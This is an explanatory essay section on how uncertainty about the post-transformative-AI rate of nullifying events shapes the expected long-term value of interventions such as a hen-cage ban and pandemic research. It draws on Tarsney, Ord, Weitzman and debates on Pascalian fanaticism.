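One upheaval every 10,000 years that preserves half of the difference adds 0.0001 × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁵. If r1 is 10⁻⁴, as in the original example, this reduces the hen ban's post-arrival term from 83 to 56. But if the world is otherwise very stable, upheavals largely determine how long effects last. The next table assumes an r1 of 10⁻⁶ between upheavals:

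| Average time between upheavals | Share preserved (q2) | Added to the rate | Post-arrival term of the hen ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| No upheavals | – | 0 | 8,333 |
| 1,000,000 years | 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 4,167 |
| 100,000 years | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,389 |
| 10,000 years | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 163 |
| 1,000 years | 0.9 | 10⁻⁴ | 83 |
| 1,000 years | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 17 |

Frequent mild upheavals can do as much damage as rare severe ones. Losing a tenth of the difference every 1,000 years adds as much to the rate as losing all of it every 10,000 years.

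A very low r1 is also hard to reconcile with a very low q. In the hen ban example, transformative AI's arrival erases 99% of the ban's effect. If something equally disruptive happened every 10,000 years, it would add 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ to r1. The addition would stay below 10⁻⁷ only if such events were at least about ten million years apart. Technological maturity or a permanently dominant institution might explain why nothing comparable would happen for so long. Without such an explanation, people who expect AI to overturn nearly everything should also expect later upheavals to overturn much of what survives it.

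## Averaging over an unknown post-arrival rate

Someone who finds several of these arguments partly convincing will have a range of possible values for r1, the rate of nullifying events after transformative AI arrives. Averaging these rates and putting the result into the formula gives the wrong answer, because the value of an effect depends on how long it lasts, and its expected duration can be much longer than the average rate implies.

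Averaging the possible rates understates how long a surviving difference can be expected to last. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, the Stern Review on the economics of climate change put extinction risk at 0.1% a year, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this is at least ten times too high. Suppose r1 is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01% a year. A surviving difference lasts 1,000 years on average at the higher rate and 10,000 at the lower one, so its expected duration is 5,500 years. The average rate is 0.055%, which implies only 1,818 years. The single rate that implies 5,500 years is about 0.018%, which is much closer to 0.01% than to 0.1%.

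The average of 1/r1 is higher than 1 divided by the average r1, unless r1 is known exactly, because a lower rate prolongs the difference by more than an equally higher rate shortens it. If the rate is 0.1% instead of the average of 0.055%, the difference lasts 818 fewer years, but if it is 0.01%, the difference lasts 8,182 more years.

### Rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻²

Now suppose someone has no idea even of the order of magnitude of r1. They might use a log-uniform distribution, which gives each tenfold range of rates the same probability. Between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻² there are six such ranges, each with a probability of one sixth:

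| Post-arrival rate (r1) | Average duration in this range | Contribution to the overall average | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 391 years | 65 years | 0.0009% |
| 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 3,909 years | 651 years | 0.009% |
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 39,087 years | 6,514 years | 0.09% |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 390,865 years | 65,144 years | 0.9% |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3.9 million years | 651,442 years | 9% |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 39 million years | 6.5 million years | 90% |

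The contributions add up to about 7.2 million years. With a and b for the lowest and highest rates, the general formula is

average of 1/r1 = (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a) = (10⁸ − 10²) / 13.8 ≈ 7.2 million.

The average rate in this distribution is 0.072% a year, which implies an expected wait of about 1,400 years before a nullifying event. The median rate is 0.001% a year, which implies 100,000 years. With the other values from the original example, the hen ban's post-arrival term is 12 at the average rate and 833 at the median rate. The correct method is to calculate the term at each possible rate and average the results, which gives about 60,000.

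Rates below 10⁻⁷ account for 90% of the expected duration, although there is only a one in six chance that the true rate is that low. The result therefore depends heavily on the lower end of the range. The expected duration would be 62 million years if the range extended down to 10⁻⁹, and 870,000 years if it stopped at 10⁻⁷.

The shape of the distribution matters even more. A uniform distribution over the same range, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻², gives equal probability to equal intervals of the rate itself, so 90% of its probability lies above 10⁻³ and the expected duration is only about 1,400 years. Two people could both call themselves completely unsure of r1 within these limits and still disagree about an effect's long-term value by a factor of 5,000.

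Limiting how long the effect can last makes the expected duration much less sensitive to the lowest rates. If the hen ban can make a difference for at most 10,000 years after the arrival, the log-uniform distribution gives an expected duration of about 7,000 years. Extending the range of rates down to 10⁻⁹ raises this only to 7,400 years.

### When the average is infinite

Some reasonable-looking distributions have no lowest rate. One is the exponential distribution, in which small rates are the most probable and ever higher ones become steadily less so. Let its average be m = 0.1% a year. Averaging the survival curve exp(−r1t) over this distribution gives the chance that a difference still exists t years after the arrival:

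1/(1 + mt).

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, studied such averages because people in experiments discount delayed rewards as if the risk of losing them fell over time. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the example of an animal that stores food without knowing how often others raid the store.

This chance falls so slowly that the expected duration is infinite. If we count only the first H years after the arrival, it is

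ln(1 + mH)/m,

which has no upper limit as H grows. Muñoz Morán's proof that the future has a finite value doesn't apply here, because r1 could be as close to zero as you like.

The expected duration is infinite only if we count years without limit. With m at 0.1%, it is 2,400 years if we stop counting after 10,000 years, 13,100 if we stop after 500 million, and 25,300 if we stop after 10¹⁴, when the last stars burn out. Each tenfold extension of the horizon adds only about 2,300 years. For an effect with a constant yearly value, the infinite average therefore makes little practical difference once there is any physical limit. But if the yearly value grows with the cube of time, as in Tarsney's model of space settlement, the total grows with roughly the cube of the horizon, so it depends almost entirely on the horizon we choose.

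In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) finds the same slow decline for a uniform distribution that starts at zero. If the rate is certain to be above some positive minimum, the survival curve eventually becomes exponential and the average duration is finite. He warns that an infinite average depends entirely on durations far longer than any observed, and that some unmodelled event could cut them off. Medians are less sensitive than averages to the lower limit of the range. In the log-uniform example, extending the range down to 10⁻⁹ roughly triples the median duration from about 56,000 years, but raises the average almost ninefold.

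Climate economics has a similar problem. *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting* (Weitzman 2009) considers climate damage whose size becomes increasingly uncertain over time. If there is even an infinitesimal probability that the right discount rate is close to zero, the expected total damage approaches infinity. That result depends partly on the growing uncertainty about damage, whereas here uncertainty about r1 is enough.

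### Survival as evidence

Tarsney's point that an unknown constant rate acts like a falling one matters most when the range of possible rates is wide. These figures use the log-uniform distribution from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² again:

| Years since the arrival | Chance that the difference still exists | Expected rate if it does | Chance at a known rate of 0.072% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 100% |
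| 100 | 94% | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 93% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 48% |
| 10,000 | 62% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.07% |
| 1,000,000 | 29% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | Practically 0 |

Averaging the rates gives nearly the same result as averaging the survival curves over the first century, but after 10,000 years the results differ by a factor of nearly 900.

Ord compares this to a radioactive isotope with an unknown half-life. The longer an atom goes without decaying, the longer we should expect it to last, although the atom has not changed. The same pattern appears in a population whose members each have their own constant failure rate, since the fragile ones fail first. *A Compounded Probability Model for Decreasing Hazard and its Inferential Properties* (2020) credits Proschan with introducing such mixtures in 1963.

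A long past can be a reason to expect a longer future even if the world is becoming less stable. Ord shows that this can happen when the true rate rises as a power of time but its scale is uncertain. This is no longer true if the rate rises exponentially, as a person's risk of death does in old age.

In the two-rate model, this evidence starts to accumulate only when transformative AI arrives. Humanity's long survival, or a law's long history, is evidence about r0, and about r1 only to the extent that the same dangers continue. So nobody can yet use the lower rates in the table to argue that the world after AI will be stable.

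Economists faced this averaging problem when choosing discount rates for distant benefits. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argues that we should average discount factors (the weights given to benefits at each date) instead of discount rates. At more distant dates, scenarios with higher rates make up less of the average, so the effective rate approaches the lowest possible one.

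One of his examples closely resembles the two-rate model. The discount rate is known until year T, after which it takes one of several constant values. The effective rate stays at its known level until T and then falls continuously. Benefits after T are still discounted at the known rate for the years before T, and a low later rate doesn't undo that reduction. Likewise, the possibility of a low r1 makes a difference that survives until arrival more valuable, but doesn't make it more likely to survive that long.

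### How much credence is enough?

Tarsney asks for a minimum credence, the lowest probability that a reasonable person could give to a favourable assumption without being overconfident. He avoids choosing a full distribution for r because the result would depend on guesses about its extremes.

For the pandemic research, he proposes a credence of at least one in a thousand that people will settle the stars, given that they survive until 3022. If they do settle the stars, he proposes a credence of at least one in a thousand that the rate of nullifying events will be 10⁻⁶ a year or lower. The research is worth 4.74 × 10⁷ vitamin grants if both happen, so a combined credence of one in a million adds about 47 vitamin grants to its expected value. The conclusion holds even if the rest of the credence goes to a future without space settlement or to a rate of 10⁻³.

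The margin is fairly wide, since the research would still match the vitamins if the joint credence were 1 in 47 million. Adding a one in a million credence that each settled star supports Bostrom's enormous population of simulated minds raises the research's expected value to at least 1.6 × 10¹¹ vitamin grants.

A reviewer of Tarsney's paper suggested a probability of perhaps 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for such populations and for settlement at 80% of the speed of light. Tarsney considers this overconfident, since both seem technically feasible and people would have understandable reasons to pursue them, but he concedes that the judgement is partly subjective. The figure of 47 does not depend on either assumption, so someone who agrees with the reviewer could still accept it.

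This result depends on space settlement. If humanity stays on Earth, the research is worth at most six vitamin grants, even if nullifying events never happen. The research would then be clearly better than a vitamin grant only if the credence in a very low rate were above one in six, rather than one in a thousand.

Small credences also have smaller effects for the hen ban, whose yearly value doesn't grow. A one-in-a-thousand credence that r1 is 10⁻⁶ adds 8.3 years of benefits, half of what the ban achieves before the arrival. The same credence in an r1 of 10⁻⁸ adds 833 years. Whether an unlikely low rate dominates the calculation therefore depends on how low it might be.

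### Relying on tiny probabilities

Tarsney is uneasy about winning the argument this way. Philosophers call a choice "Pascalian" when it depends on tiny probabilities of extreme outcomes, after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of heaven makes belief in God worthwhile. They call someone "fanatical" who is always willing to choose on that basis.

He suggests measuring the problem by arranging each option's possible outcomes from worst to best, removing the same small probability from both ends, and increasing that probability until a different option comes out ahead. If removing very little changes which option is better, the choice is highly Pascalian. In the pandemic example, the research may be better only because of outcomes with a joint probability of around 10⁻¹⁸ or less. With more optimistic assumptions, one might have to ignore a probability of 10⁻⁸ or more before the vitamins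 became the better choice. He doesn't know how small this probability must be before people should start to distrust expected value.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that the relevant probabilities need not be tiny. It gives a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, perhaps space settlement or a benign superintelligent AI with a permanent advantage over its competitors. When a commenter asked why the figure was not 0.5% or 50%, the author said it was a subjective judgement, but that 0.5% seemed clearly too low.

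This reply works for r1. In the log-uniform example, 90% of the expected duration comes from rates that together have a one in six chance of being right, and most people accept decisions that depend on such odds. But even if r1 is likely to be low, a particular project may still be unlikely to matter. Tarsney's $1 million grant has only a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of determining whether civilisation survives, and that chance would be the same if everyone knew that civilisation would be safe after 3022. For small donations, the worry about fanaticism therefore comes mostly from p and q.

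A common defence of expected value uses a chain of trades. The chain starts with a certain benefit of 10,000 QALYs, the value of the vitamin grant. Each trade reduces the chance of success by a tenth and makes the benefit ten times as large. Most altruists would accept the first trade, and it is hard to see why they should refuse the same offer again. After 300 trades, the chance of success is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Someone who prefers the original grant to the final gamble has to refuse at least one trade or have circular preferences. But someone who accepts every trade gives up saving about 333 lives for a gamble that will almost certainly achieve nothing.

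Tarsney has also developed a compromise based on stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of total value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. If we are very unsure how much value the rest of the world contains, a modest certain benefit barely changes the chance of reaching any given total, and a tiny chance of an enormous benefit may raise that chance more at every level. The gamble then dominates, and even people who reject fanaticism should choose it. When neither option dominates, his view permits them to ignore the small probability.

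He thinks our uncertainty about the rest of the world is probably large enough that we are required to choose the research whenever it has the higher expected value. But he calls this conclusion "not particularly robust", because other reasonable estimates would make choosing the research optional.

### Why q and r1 must be averaged together

The carry-over q is also uncertain and may be related to r1. The post-arrival term contains q/r1, so we need the average of that ratio. Averaging q and 1/r1 separately and multiplying the results is correct only if the two are uncorrelated.

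Consider two equally likely futures:

- Reset and lock in: a new power replaces nearly all existing rules and then keeps its own for a very long time. Here q is 10⁻⁶ and r1 is 10⁻⁸.
- Muddle through: many of today's institutions survive, but ordinary politics continues. Here q is 0.1 and r1 is 10⁻³.

In both futures q/r1 is 100, so its average is 100, and the hen ban's post-arrival term is 83, as in the original example. If we instead average q and 1/r1 separately, we get about 0.05 and about 50 million, whose product is 2.5 million. This overstates the ban's long-term value by a factor of 25,000, because it combines the good chance of surviving in one future with the great stability of the other.

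The error can also go the other way. Suppose the two equally likely futures are "preserve and lock in", where today's rules become nearly permanent, and "reset and stay turbulent", where little survives and nothing lasts. The separate averages of q and 1/r1 stay exactly the same, but the ratio changes:

| How q and r1 are related | Average of q/r1 | Hen ban's post-arrival term |
|---|---|---|
| Reset and lock in, or muddle through | 100 | 83 |
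| Uncorrelated | 2.5 million | 2.1 million |
| Preserve and lock in, or reset and stay turbulent | 5 million | 4.2 million |

Published calculations often exclude the harmful kind of correlation by assumption. To calculate his minimum credences, Tarsney assumes that his uncertain inputs are independent or that favourable values tend to occur together, which he finds natural for the survival of civilisation. Weitzman assumes that an investment's payoff is uncorrelated with the state of the world, and notes that the mathematics is more complicated otherwise.

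For an ordinary law, q and r1 could be correlated in either direction. A group strong enough to keep its rules for a million years could also discard everyone else's, so a low r1 would go with a low q. Existing governments might instead use AI to entrench their current laws, so a low r1 would go with a high q. And if the upheaval of AI's arrival were followed by similar ones, a low q would go with a high r1.

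The average is extremely sensitive to the probability of "preserve and lock in". If that probability is 1%, and the other 99% is divided between "reset and lock in" and "muddle through", the average of q/r1 rises from 100 to about 100,000. The most useful probability to estimate is therefore the chance that the ban's effect survives the arrival, the world then becomes very stable, and people still keep hens.
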